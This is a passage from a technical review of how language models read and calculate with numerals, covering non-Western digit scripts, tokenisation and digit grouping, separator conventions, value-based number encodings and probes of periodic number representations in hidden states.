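The gains from better prompts are small by comparison. A native-language expression multiplies the odds by 1.45, a fully native prompt by 1.27, and a native prompt with a list of digits by 1.79. In the Devanagari example, that last prompt would raise accuracy from 35% to 49%, still far below 80%. The order of the first two also conflicts with the reported average scores, which were higher with a fully native prompt than with a native expression alone. One reason may be that the regression leaves out Gemini and five scripts (Adlam,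 Balinese, Javanese, N'Ko and Osmanya), where accuracy was too low to estimate the effects reliably.

### How far can three models separate script from tokenisation?

Taken at face value, the regression suggests that tokenisation explains only a small part of the loss. A Devanagari digit has three bytes, so it can take at most three tokens, while GPT-4o uses between a third and a half of a token per Western digit. The largest possible difference is therefore about 2.7 tokens per digit, which would multiply the odds by 0.59. The Devanagari coefficient multiplies them by a further 0.14, an effect that would take about ten extra tokens per digit to match.

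But this comparison depends on an accurate estimate of the token effect, and the data limit how well it can be estimated. Because the regression gives each script its own coefficient, it can estimate the token effect only from differences within a script. Some of these differences come from the numerals themselves. For example, GPT-4o uses two tokens for four Western digits and three for eight, which has little to do with breaking a character into bytes. The rest come from differences between tokenisers, and with Gemini excluded, the regression includes only three models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

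The regression also assumes that a script carries the same penalty in all three models. Suppose one company trained its model on much more Tamil than the others did, and its tokeniser has more Tamil tokens for the same reason. The model would be better at Tamil calculations and would also use fewer tokens per digit. The regression can't represent one model's advantage in one script, so it would attribute some of that advantage to the lower token count. It could also underestimate the effect of tokens, because it assumes a linear effect and the real one may not be linear. Going from one token per digit to two could be far more harmful than going from a third of a token to half a token.

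The small p-values don't remove this problem, because they reflect thousands of answers from only three models, which provide little evidence about how much the effects vary between models. The script coefficient also combines the effect of unfamiliar signs with that of anything else that distinguishes a script in all three models, including the rarity of its digits in training data and the difficulty of writing answers in it.

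### Chinese and Persian in the test

Chinese has the largest penalty, but its test changes the structure of the numerals as well as the digit signs. Reddy and colleagues list the positional digits 〇 to 九 in their table of scripts, whereas their Chinese calculations use multiplicative numerals, and a model may have to write its answer in that form too. The other scripts in the regression mostly need only a ten-entry lookup. Testing positional Chinese numerals such as 三八二六九九五 would show how much of the penalty comes from the structure.

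Persian has the smallest penalty, but this result doesn't directly apply to Arabic-Indic digits. Even for Persian, Claude converted only 67% of the numbers correctly, while GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 3.3 converted all of them correctly.

### Right values in the wrong digits

Reddy and colleagues scored answers by exact match, so an answer of 7 counted as wrong if the key had 七. They separately recorded answers with the correct value in the wrong form, but they published this breakdown for the experiment on separators, not the one on scripts. It is therefore unclear how many of the errors in Devanagari or Tamil were arithmetic errors.

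Other work suggests the number could be large. *KhatianDoc* (2026) tested models on Bengali land records, where both the prompt and the reference answers use Bengali digits. GPT-4o Mini answered in Western digits on 97 of 107 documents, and exact-match scoring marked those answers wrong even when the value was right. The other five models mostly kept to Bengali or mixed digits.

The opposite mismatch has also distorted results. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) re-examined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. Its questions use Western digits, but some models answered the Bengali ones in Bengali digits, which the usual scoring program didn't convert. Gemma 3 27B scored 45.2% in Bengali, while the smaller Gemma 3 12B scored 74.0%. After the researchers converted the digits and corrected other faults in the data and scoring,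 the 27B model rose to 91.2% and the 12B model to 85.6%. Peter and colleagues identify the Bengali digits as the main cause of the Gemma models' low scores.

Reddy and colleagues' prompts explicitly asked for answers in the script of the question, which should have reduced such mismatches. But the large models in their study may not follow that instruction equally well, and a native-language prompt may improve the score partly by making them follow it.

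The same caution applies to Gemini's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro converted about 90% of numbers correctly but was the worst of the four large models at calculating. Reddy and colleagues suggest that its one-token-per-digit tokeniser may contribute to its similarly low scores on separators. But Qwen3 4B also uses one token per digit and was the best of the small models on separators. On the corrected MGSM problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at least 98.8% in every language.

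A limit on output length might explain the contrast. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, which generates intermediate steps before its answer. If those steps use up the token limit, it returns no answer. Reddy and colleagues describe failures of this kind among the small models and in the separator experiment, but do not show that such failures caused Gemini's low scores on scripts.

### Arabic-Indic digits

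Alhumud, Alhammadi and Khan (2026), in *ArabicNumBench*, tested 71 models on reading numbers in Arabic text. Of the 210 items, 35 are numerals in Arabic-Indic digits, 35 are numerals in Western digits, and the rest ask for numbers from addresses, dates, quantities and prices. The researchers used four prompt styles and collected 59,010 answers. They could have compared the two sets of digits directly, but they report only combined scores.

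Those scores depend heavily on the prompt. With no examples, the models averaged 28.8%. Three worked examples raised the average to 74.5%, and examples that also showed the reasoning raised it to 80.1%. GPT-4o-mini went from 26.7% to 97.6% with three plain examples. The examples more likely showed it what kind of answer the test expected, since three seem too few to teach it to read Arabic-Indic digits.

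The way the researchers extracted answers makes this more plausible. Their program first looked for a marker such as the Arabic for "the final answer", and if it found none, it could use the last number in the output. That may be the wrong number if the model repeats an address containing three of them, and the program may find no number at all if the model spells it out in words. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 28.6% without examples, 99.0% with plain examples and 30.5% with examples that included reasoning. Its ability to read digits can't have changed that much between prompts, so most of the variation must come from the form of its answers or from the extraction.

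The best results limit how many numerals those models could have misread. Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Qwen models scored 99.05% under at least one prompt, which is 208 correct answers out of 210. Even if both errors were on plain Arabic-Indic numerals, the model read at least 33 of the 35 correctly. Alhumud and colleagues also measured how often a correct answer used the expected set of digits. The averages for each developer's models ranged from 84% for Qwen to 100% for Cohere, so some models read the value correctly but wrote it in the other set.

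Good models can therefore read Arabic-Indic numerals, but the benchmark does not test whether they can calculate with them. It is similar to Reddy and colleagues' translation task, on which large models also did well, rather than their arithmetic task.

### New signs with a key

Using invented digits avoids the influence of anything a model has already learned about a rare script. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) replaced the digits and operators in five additions with new symbols, gave the models a key and asked for the sum. The additions ranged from 854 + 936 to 49053 + 76812, and each model attempted each one ten times.

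When the symbols were meaningless strings of letters, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time and DeepSeek V3 100%. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 were right 100% and 96% of the time. So a model doesn't need much exposure to a set of digits to add with them, provided it has a key.

These conditions were much easier than those in Reddy and colleagues' study. The numbers were shorter, there was no multiplication, and spaces separated the symbols, so no token could merge two digits. Models could also write out their working, and the scoring accepted answers in either Western digits or the new symbols. Both studies tested GPT-4o, and its success here makes it less likely that unfamiliar signs are themselves an obstacle. The remaining possible obstacles are long answers in rare digits, fragmented tokens and no room for intermediate steps.

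Familiar words caused more trouble than meaningless strings. In one condition, "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071 =, with each word or comma representing a digit or operator. GPT-4o always attempted the sum in conditions of this kind, but its accuracy fell to 40%. The reasoning model o1 got 94% right, and when it failed, it answered the question instead. De Leeuw and colleagues report exactly the same accuracy for R1 as for GPT-4o in all four conditions that used words. This is an unlikely coincidence, so R1's results need confirmation. But the drop in GPT-4o's accuracy suggests that a symbol's existing associations can interfere with its use as a digit. Chinese numerals might be vulnerable to this because their characters also form parts of ordinary words.

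### New numeral systems

A new numeral system can be much harder to learn than new digit symbols. The French word for 29, *vingt-neuf*, means twenty plus nine, while the Bengali word means thirty minus one. Neither contains a word for the operation, so a learner has to infer it. Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, using ten puzzles from linguistics competitions, each based on the numerals of a different language.

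They replaced the real words with invented ones so that a model couldn't rely on what it had learned about the language. In a puzzle based on Drehu, a language of New Caledonia that counts in twenties, one line is "masaad pagig nge masaad opbob = 31". If masaad is 1, pagig 20 and opbob 10, this means 1 × 20 + 1 + 10. Another version includes the operators, as in "(masaad × pagig) + masaad + opbob = 31".

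o1-mini solved nearly all the puzzles when they used familiar operators but often failed when they didn't. Marking the operations with unfamiliar symbols or words didn't reliably help, and unfamiliar words sometimes made the results worse, probably because the model then had to work out which words were numbers and which were operations. The smaller reasoning model in the study, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, also did better with familiar operators.

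Bhattacharya and colleagues then changed one feature of a numeral system at a time in much simpler puzzles. GPT-4 and o1-mini handled a reversed order of digits and numerals formed by subtraction. GPT-4o and o1-mini also solved puzzles in every base tested from 4 to 19. The models could therefore handle new signs or a new base separately, but could not reliably work out how a numeral combined several operations when those operations were unmarked.

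The puzzles show that a lookup from new signs to old ones covers only one part of what independence from notation would require. They don't measure how a model represents a number once it has decoded the numeral. The result also doesn't directly explain the low scores on Chinese numerals, because models have seen the Chinese system in training and don't need to infer its rules from a few lines.

The difficulty is also smaller in newer models. Li and Sproat (2026), in *Last Words*, invented six systems of number names with different rules. They gave models the names of 1 to 30, the tens and a few larger numbers, then asked for the names of 500 unseen numbers below one million. In the simplest system, 2022 is "kei kero kei fotik sei", literally "two thousand two ten two". Others swap the tens and units, as German does, or put "thousand" before its multiplier, so that 2,000 becomes "thousand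 two".

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very poorly on three of the six systems when it reasoned directly from the examples, and it got almost no names completely right when it had to write a program for the rules first. Claude Opus 4.8, released by Anthropic in May 2026, made no errors in four systems. In the other two, the fault was a bug in the answer key. The exception for "one thousand" was supposed to apply only to the multiplier one, but the bug extended it to every multiplier that begins with the digit 1, such as 163. Li and Sproat conclude that Opus 4.8 inferred the more natural rule and effectively solved the task.

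In their test, models convert Western digits into number names, whereas in Bhattacharya and colleagues' puzzles they work out values from number names. Models in the newer test therefore start from a familiar notation and don't have to calculate with an unfamiliar one. They still have to learn a numeral system from a few dozen examples, though, and the later of two Claude models released eight months apart did much better than the earlier one.

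### Newer and reasoning models

Arithmetic in Western digits has improved quickly too. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test updated in June 2026, tested models on seven multiplications, five times each. The hardest was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, which no model solved in May 2025. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right.

Reddy and colleagues tested none of those three models, so the penalties in their regression can't safely be applied to them. A model that reasons before answering can rewrite २७ + १५ as 27 + 15 and then add the Western numerals. High accuracy in Devanagari would then show that it can translate and calculate in sequence, but not that its hidden states represent २७ and 27 in the same way. Tests without written reasoning therefore remain informative about whether a model uses a shared code, even if it would score perfectly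 with written reasoning. Number words raise the same issue within a familiar script, and for these de Varda and colleagues compare accuracy with the circuits that produce the answers.

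## Tokenisation experiments: the same digits, divided differently

Because script and tokenisation usually change together, some researchers isolate the effect of tokenisation by keeping Western digits and moving only the token boundaries. Accuracy often changes with the split, sometimes by a large margin. It wouldn't if the model represented a number such as 8302080 in the same way however its tokeniser split it.

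### Grouping from the left and from the right

In 2024, Singh and Strouse tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left. OpenAI's interface accepts text, not tokens, so they used commas to change where the digits were divided. The tokeniser splits 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0, but it splits 8,302,080 into 8, 302 and 080, with the commas as separate tokens. The models had to add pairs of numbers with seven to nine digits, after seeing up to eight worked examples in the same format. With eight examples, commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on 90 problems from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

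Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in the same positions. Since formats like 8#302#080 are unfamiliar, commas probably don't help just because they are common in large numbers in ordinary text. Commas also add tokens, which give a model more steps of computation. To test whether this explained the improvement, Singh and Strouse used separators to group the digits in threes from the left, as in 830,208,0, and separately added spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change recovered the lost accuracy, and the misplaced separators often made it worse.

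The sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 shows why the direction of grouping might matter.

| | Grouped from the right | Grouped from the left |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers to add | 8 · 302 · 080 | 830 · 208 · 0 |
| | 3 · 529 · 456 | 352 · 945 · 6 |
| Answer | 11 · 831 · 536 | 118 · 315 · 36 |

When digits are grouped from the right, each token of the answer is the sum of the two tokens above it: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. In other sums, a group may also receive a carry of 1 from the group to its right.

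With groups from the left, 0 + 6 gives 6, and 208 + 945 gives 1153, so 153 stays and 1 carries over. Then 830 + 352 + 1 gives 1183. Joined together, 1183, 153 and 6 give the correct digits, but the answer's tokens divide them in different places. In the token 315, the 3 comes from the end of 1183 and the 15 from the start of 153. The boundaries shift because the answer has one more digit than either number being added.

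Singh and Strouse then gave GPT-3.5 1,300 problems in which they controlled the length of the answer. When the digits were grouped from the left, the model solved only 8.25% of the problems whose answers were longer than either number being added, compared with about 94% of the others. In nearly all its errors on the longer answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. In the example above, the fourth digit is the 3 that has to move from one group's sum into the next token. The number of carries made little difference.

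Misalignment between the two numbers being added did much less harm. In two thirds of the problems that GPT-3.5 handled well, one number was longer than the other, so their digit groups covered different powers of ten. Even if every error in this set came from those problems, the model solved more than 90% of them. It did badly only when the answer's groups lined up with those of neither number.

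GPT-3.5 could also regroup digits if it wrote them out. When the examples showed it how to repeat the problem with commas before answering, it did almost as well as when the problem had commas from the start. Accuracy improved much less when the examples put commas only in the answer. Reddy and colleagues found a similar gap between converting and calculating across scripts.

The gap between the two groupings was smaller in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, and smaller still in the June 2023 version of GPT-4. It widened in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse assume is a smaller model. They conclude that larger models are better at overcoming an awkward tokenisation, although OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of these models.

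### Moving the boundaries without separators

With open models, researchers can change the token boundaries without changing the text. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. Its accuracy was 36.5% when the digits were grouped from the left, as usual, and 70.2% when they were grouped from the right, which it had not seen in training.

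In *From Digits to Decisions*, Hugging Face found a smaller gain with Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose average accuracy on addition rose from 0.699 to 0.791 when digits were grouped from the right. But grouping from the left did slightly better when the length of the numbers being added was a multiple of three and the answer was one digit longer. Both methods split a six-digit number the same way, for example, so only the grouping of the answer differed. This agrees with Singh and Strouse's finding that regrouping the answer alone helps little. It also shows that misalignment doesn't always hurt, because the groups in a seven-digit answer split from the left don't line up with those in the six-digit numbers.

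Models perform less well when the tokenisation changes more drastically. Zheng and colleagues split all the text in 20 benchmarks into single characters, and Llama 3.1 kept 79.4% of its usual performance on average. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82% to 66%, though the change affected the words as well as the numbers. When Hugging Face split numbers into single digits for Llama 3, the model's accuracy in addition dropped quickly as the numbers grew longer. A model can therefore recognise a number that is split in an unfamiliar way but still be unable to calculate with it reliably.

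Changing how numbers are split into tokens after a model has been trained always puts it at some disadvantage, because it learned from numbers split differently. Singh and Strouse suggested training the same architecture on the same data with different ways of tokenising numbers. Hugging Face did this with five models of about 1.45 billion parameters, each trained on about 120 billion tokens. The table gives each model's average accuracy over the four arithmetic operations.

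| Digits | Byte-pair encoding only | Threes from the left | Threes from the right | Single digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Splitting numbers into single digits worked best by a wide margin once numbers had three digits or more. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers took the tokenisers from different models. The tokenisers therefore also differ in how they divide words, and models with larger vocabularies had fewer layers to keep the total size equal. The two columns for three-digit grouping avoid this problem because both use Llama 3's vocabulary, and they show a small but consistent advantage for grouping from the right.

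### Separators that change the meaning

Separators can change a numeral's meaning as well as its tokens. In the United States, 4.359 is slightly more than four, but in much of Europe and Latin America it can mean four thousand three hundred and fifty-nine. Reddy and colleagues rewrote their 336 calculations in six conventions, all with Western digits, and fitted a regression like the one they used for scripts, with the American and British convention as the baseline. The table also shows how common each convention was among the numbers they could classify in their sampled corpora.

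| Grouping mark and decimal mark | Example | Share of corpora | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | 80% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, point | 922,436.38 | 63.3% | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| Thin space, point | 922 436.38 | 8.3% | −0.991 | 0.37 | 60% |
| Apostrophe, comma | 922'436,38 | 2.1% | −1.278 | 0.28 | 53% |
| Comma in the Indian pattern, point | 9,22,436.38 | 9.5% | −1.342 | 0.26 | 51% |
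| Thin space, comma | 922 436,38 | 10.2% | −1.460 | 0.23 | 48% |
| Point, comma | 922.436,38 | 6.6% | −2.259 | 0.10 | 29% |

Swapping the comma and the point has the largest penalty, and token boundaries can't explain it. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 split the digits of 922.436,38 into 922, 436 and 38, as they do for 922,436.38. Of the six conventions, only the Indian one divides the digits differently in these models. Rarity alone doesn't explain the penalty either, because numbers with apostrophes are even rarer and have a smaller one.

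Reddy and colleagues point out that many of the point-separated groups in training text are IP addresses, the numerical labels of computers on a network, which rarely appear in calculations. The ambiguity of the point may matter at least as much. In 922.436,38 + 4.359, a model that reads 4.359 as a decimal will answer 922.440,739 instead of 926.795,38. They would count this as an arithmetic error, which was the main kind of error that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o made with this convention.

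The effect of the prompts supports this explanation. Asking for the answer in the same format as the question lowered the log-odds of success by 0.793, compared with accepting any format. When the prompt also named the two marks, the drop was only 0.075, so this hint doubled the odds of success on the same task. The researchers call its effect negligible, but that holds only in comparison with the easier task of answering in any format. Two worked examples helped far more, with a coefficient of +1.694. The regression doesn't show whether either aid helped most when the comma and point were swapped.

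These results also fit Singh and Strouse's finding that a full stop works about as well as a comma between groups. Their experiments used only whole numbers, so there was no decimal mark to confuse with the separator, and eight examples made the convention clear.

### Is the effect in the input or the output?

A tokeniser divides the answer as well as the question, and a model learns by predicting the answer one token at a time. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) argue in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* that how hard arithmetic is to learn depends mainly on how the answer is divided.

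To answer 347 + 231, a model with three-digit tokens has to produce 578 in a single step, whereas a model with single-digit tokens can produce 5, 7 and 8 in turn. Random guessing has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the whole answer right in both cases, but the feedback in training is different. If the three-digit model predicts 579, it receives no credit for the correct 5 and 7, because 579 is treated like any other wrong token. The single-digit model receives separate feedback on each digit.

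Baeumel and colleagues tested this on small transformers of about 3.4 million parameters, trained from scratch to add numbers with sums up to 999. All the models shared a vocabulary with a token for every number from 0 to 999, so the researchers could split the question, the answer, or both into single digits. They also reversed the digits, turning 347 + 231 = 578 into 743 + 132 = 875. A model that writes single digits then starts with the units and never needs a carry from a column it hasn't reached.

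They trained 720 models across four designs, using 18 combinations of training settings and ten random starting points for each. The table gives each design's average accuracy on 500 unseen sums, taken over its five best checkpoints (saved states of a model during training). The last column shows which digits of the answer a linear probe could read from the hidden state at the equals sign, before the model had written anything.

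| Question | Answer | Accuracy | Digits readable at the equals sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 1.000 | Units |
| Single digits | Whole number | 0.989 | Units, tens and hundreds |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 0.986 | Units |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 0.853 | Units (less clearly), tens and hundreds |

The accuracies alone don't support the argument. Writing whole numbers instead of single digits lowers accuracy by 0.072 on average, and reading whole numbers lowers it by 0.075, so the two mixed designs are practically tied. Choosing the five best checkpoints also hides how often training went badly.

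The training curves are better evidence. Under the same training settings, models that read and wrote numbers as single digits learned quickly from every starting point, while those that read and wrote them as whole numbers did not learn reliably. Models that read one format and wrote the other behaved like the unmixed models that wrote answers in the same format.

The probe results divide the models in the same way. Probe accuracy for the tens and hundreds digits stayed near chance (10%) in every layer of models that wrote one digit at a time, whereas all three digits were readable by the last layer in models that wrote the whole number at once. Baeumel and colleagues propose that a model computes what its next token requires, and that training puts no direct pressure on it to compute more.

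They then repeated the experiment with digits in the usual order, so the hundreds digit comes first and may depend on a carry from digits the model hasn't written yet. The accuracies support their argument more clearly here. All eight selected checkpoints that wrote single digits scored 1.000, while the eight that wrote whole numbers scored between 0.870 and 1.000.

But the probes in this version also show that the input format matters. Among models that wrote their answers digit by digit, a probe could read the tens digit in advance 69% of the time if the model had read numbers whole, but only 29% of the time if it had read them digit by digit. These models had the same output task, so the way they read the question must have affected what they computed in advance.

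This complicates comparisons between scripts. Suppose a tokeniser has three-digit tokens for Western digits but only single-digit tokens for Devanagari. At the equals sign, the model might have computed all of 578 in the Western sum but only the ५ of ५७८ in the Devanagari one. The two hidden states would differ even if the model represented the numbers being added identically. A researcher comparing them could mistake a difference in the next token for a difference in how the model represents numbers.

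### How far the argument reaches

Existing large models use one tokeniser for both input and output, so nobody can run the same test on them, and the available evidence is indirect. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reports that large models with multi-digit tokens develop separate pathways for the units, tens and hundreds, while those with single-digit tokens develop only one. The models differ in how they read numbers as well as how they write them, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the output.

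Longer answers are also different because a model with three-digit tokens never has to produce the whole number at once. It writes an eight-digit answer, for example, in three steps. Baeumel and colleagues also note that later stages of training may reward a complete solution instead of each token, and that written reasoning lets a model work out intermediate results before answering.

The way a model writes numbers could shape the procedure it learns, and that procedure could then depend on receiving numbers in a particular form. This would be consistent with the argument and with Singh and Strouse's finding that regrouping only the answer helped GPT-3.5 much less than regrouping the question as well. Singh and Strouse changed the format given to an already trained model, whereas Baeumel and colleagues changed what a model had to learn.

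If tokenisation changes the task, comparisons of arithmetic ability should account for it. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on mathematical or numerical reasoning from four major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 stated how the models they tested tokenised numbers. Of the other 109 papers, 83 compared models that use single-digit tokens with models that use multi-digit tokens, without mentioning the difference. Baeumel and colleagues don't show that those papers reached wrong conclusions, and they say the effect could range from negligible to decisive.

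### Giving the model the value directly

Another approach is to give the model a number's value directly, so that its representation doesn't depend on how a tokeniser divides the digits. Software could convert 27 and २७ to the same value and give both the same embedding. The software, not the model, would then be treating the two forms as the same number, as happens when NFKC converts fullwidth digits.

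The simplest method, xVal, multiplies a single learned vector by the number. Its main weakness, according to *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025), is that language models rescale their hidden states, which can erase information held in a vector's length. To limit this loss, xVal scales all numbers into the range from −5 to 5, which leaves little room to distinguish numbers that are close together.

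A method called FoNE represents a number by its positions on several circles, much like the digit circles that Levy and Geva propose for ordinary models. The number 27 lies 0.7 of a turn around a circle that repeats every 10, and 0.27 of a turn around one that repeats every 100. Adding 15 moves these positions by 0.5 and 0.15 of a turn, to 1.2 (the same position as 0.2) and 0.42, which are the positions for 42. Addition therefore needs no separate carrying step. Kreitner and colleagues show that multiplication has no such shortcut, because a network has to recover the digits, multiply them and encode the product again.

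Their own method, BitTokens, uses the binary format in which computers normally store decimals:

$$v = \pm\,(1.f_1 f_2 \ldots f_{52})_2 \times 2^{e}$$

The subscript 2 marks a binary number, each $f$ is a binary digit and $e$ sets the power of two. For example, 27 is 1.1011 in binary times 2⁴, so the sign is positive, $e$ is 4 and the first four digits after the point are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The sign takes 1 bit, the power takes 11 and the digits after the point take 52. Each of the 64 bits has its own place in the embedding, and the model predicts all the bits of an answer in one step.

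Kreitner and colleagues trained small models on ordinary text and 30 million generated problems for each numerical task. With BitTokens, a single model was nearly perfect at comparing, adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Models using FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division, and those using xVal did poorly on everything. Of the two conventional tokenisers, the one that used single digits again did better than the one that used groups of three. But both beat all the single-token methods at calculating the mean of a list, probably because writing an answer over several steps lets a model do more computation.

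BitTokens gives every value exactly one encoding, as a shared code would require. But Kreitner and colleagues leave open how a full-scale system would find numbers in text, interpret different notations and write answers in the right format.

Replacing a numeral with its value can also discard information that matters. The codes 007 and 7 have the same value but may refer to different things. *ANI* (2026) makes this objection to xVal, which often loses a number's role as a name or label.

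Dutulescu and colleagues avoid this loss by keeping the usual digit tokens and placing an extra token before them, with an embedding computed from the number's value. When the model is generating a number, the value isn't known yet, so the model uses an estimate from its current hidden state. They trained models with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on numbers of up to seven digits. The extra token raised the share of exactly correct answers from 68.7% to 72.4%.

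The improvement was uneven. Accuracy on divisions with a fractional answer rose from 46.4% to 64.6%, but accuracy on remainders fell from 7.6% to 5.1%. Accuracy on multiplication rose from 24.5% to 36.7%, but NumeroLogic, a method that supplies only a number's digit count, reached 54.5%. Supplying a number's value therefore doesn't always help more than supplying its digit count.

These experiments have not yet produced a better tokeniser for general use. *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, compared standard byte-pair encoding with three alternatives: retraining models to use controlled groups of digits, special encodings for numbers, and models that read bytes. None of the alternatives achieved a better trade-off between arithmetic and general language ability than byte-pair encoding. The near-perfect scores of BitTokens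 come from small models trained on a very large number of generated calculations, so they may not carry over to general-purpose models.

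## Periodic and digit-by-digit codes inside models

To learn what models do with a number after it is tokenised, researchers have examined embeddings and hidden states, and they keep finding patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. These periods suit decimal numerals because a number's last digit determines its remainder when divided by 2, 5 or 10. Nearly all of the evidence comes from Western digits, and none comes from the digits of another script.

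### From a circle to a helix

A circular code for the units digit, like the one built into FoNE, places the number $n$ at $n/10$ of a turn round a circle. Both 27 (2.7 turns) and 37 (3.7 turns) are therefore 0.7 of the way round, at the point (cos 252°, sin 252°), or about (−0.31, −0.95). Their position on this circle gives the last digit, 7, but doesn't distinguish the two numbers.

Circles with other periods can. The table gives positions as fractions of a turn.

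| Period of the circle | 27 | 28 | 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The circle with period 2 puts 27 and 28 on opposite sides, and the circle with period 20 does the same for 27 and 37. The circle with period 100 gives every number from 0 to 99 its own position, but 27 and 28 are only a hundredth of a turn apart, so a little noise could make a model confuse them. A model with several circles can use the short periods to separate neighbours and the longer ones to tell 27 from 37.

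Adding a direction along which numbers steadily increase turns a circle into a helix. It resembles a spiral staircase with ten steps per turn, on which 37 is directly above 27. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted a helix with one line and several circles to the hidden states of three models:

$$h(n) \approx C\,B(n)^{\top}, \qquad B(n) = \left[\,n,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T_k}\right]$$

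With the four chosen periods (2, 5, 10 and 100), $B(n)$ has nine entries. The matrix $C$, estimated by regression, gives each entry a direction and a size in the hidden state.

### Digit probes and the helix

Levy and Geva tested their digit circles with a separate probe for each digit, in many bases. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on another 200. In base 10, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In most other bases, accuracy was at most about 20%, although it was higher in base 5. Reading the whole number from a single circle with 2,000 positions worked less than 1% of the time.

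These probes can't distinguish a code for separate digits from the circles in the table. On a circle for the tens digit, every number from 20 to 29 is at the same position, 0.2 of a turn. On the circle with period 100, the same numbers run from 0.20 to 0.29. If a probe turns that circle back by 0.045, each number is closest to the position of its correct tens digit, so the probe reads the digit correctly even though the model has no separate code for it.

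To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and edited the hidden state to move one digit to the opposite side of its circle. This should change that digit by 5, so moving the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. Depending on the digit, the model gave exactly the intended number 10–15% of the time and came close about half the time. Substituting a random number would succeed 0.1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the answer, but the model may also represent the number in other ways, since most edits didn't produce the exact number intended.

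Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers from 0 to 99. Periods 2, 5 and 10 were strong in GPT-J's hidden states, and they fitted a helix with these periods and 100. They chose 100 partly because it was also strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10, so some of the helix's decimal character comes from their own assumption. The helix doesn't continue smoothly past 99, because GPT-J's hidden states jump at 100 along their main direction of variation. This suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently.

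They then patched the fitted helix into GPT-J in place of the real hidden state for one of the numbers being added. At the best layer, this raised the model's score for the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real state and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. For integer division and multiplication by 1.5, however, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the hidden state, so it leaves out something the model uses for those tasks.

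Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add two numbers by adding their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. The identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y would make this possible, but they couldn't find where a model computes it.

### Agreement between models

Štefánik and colleagues let a probe find its own periods. For a hidden state $x$, their sinusoidal probe gives every candidate number $r$ from 0 to 999 a score:

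$$\text{score}(r) = \sum_j a_j \sin(\varphi_j + f_j r)\,(Wx)_j$$

The matrix $W$ extracts features from the hidden state. Each feature $j$ has a single wave, with amplitude $a_j$, frequency $f_j$ and phase $\varphi_j$, all of which the probe learns in training. The probe outputs the candidate with the highest score. Since the scores have to follow waves, the probe has little scope to memorise individual numbers.

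The researchers trained probes on numbers in ordinary text, such as recipes and medical records, and tested them on numbers left out of training. Accuracy was above 90% in most layers of the six models and was lowest mainly in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one middle layer also worked well on most other layers, so the format changes little as the model processes a number.

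They also ranked the frequencies in the embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The same 63 frequencies ranked highest in all eight. They chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement, so the figure itself means little, but agreement was much lower for word fragments shared by the same models.

Longer numbers are harder to recover. In a number such as 123456789, which Llama splits into 123, 456 and 789, the probe has to recover the earlier tokens from the hidden state at 789. In Llama's 1B model, it recovered the token just before the last with 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly once numbers had more than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back. A more general method for reading hidden states recovered far less, which shows that an unsuitable probe can easily make information seem absent.

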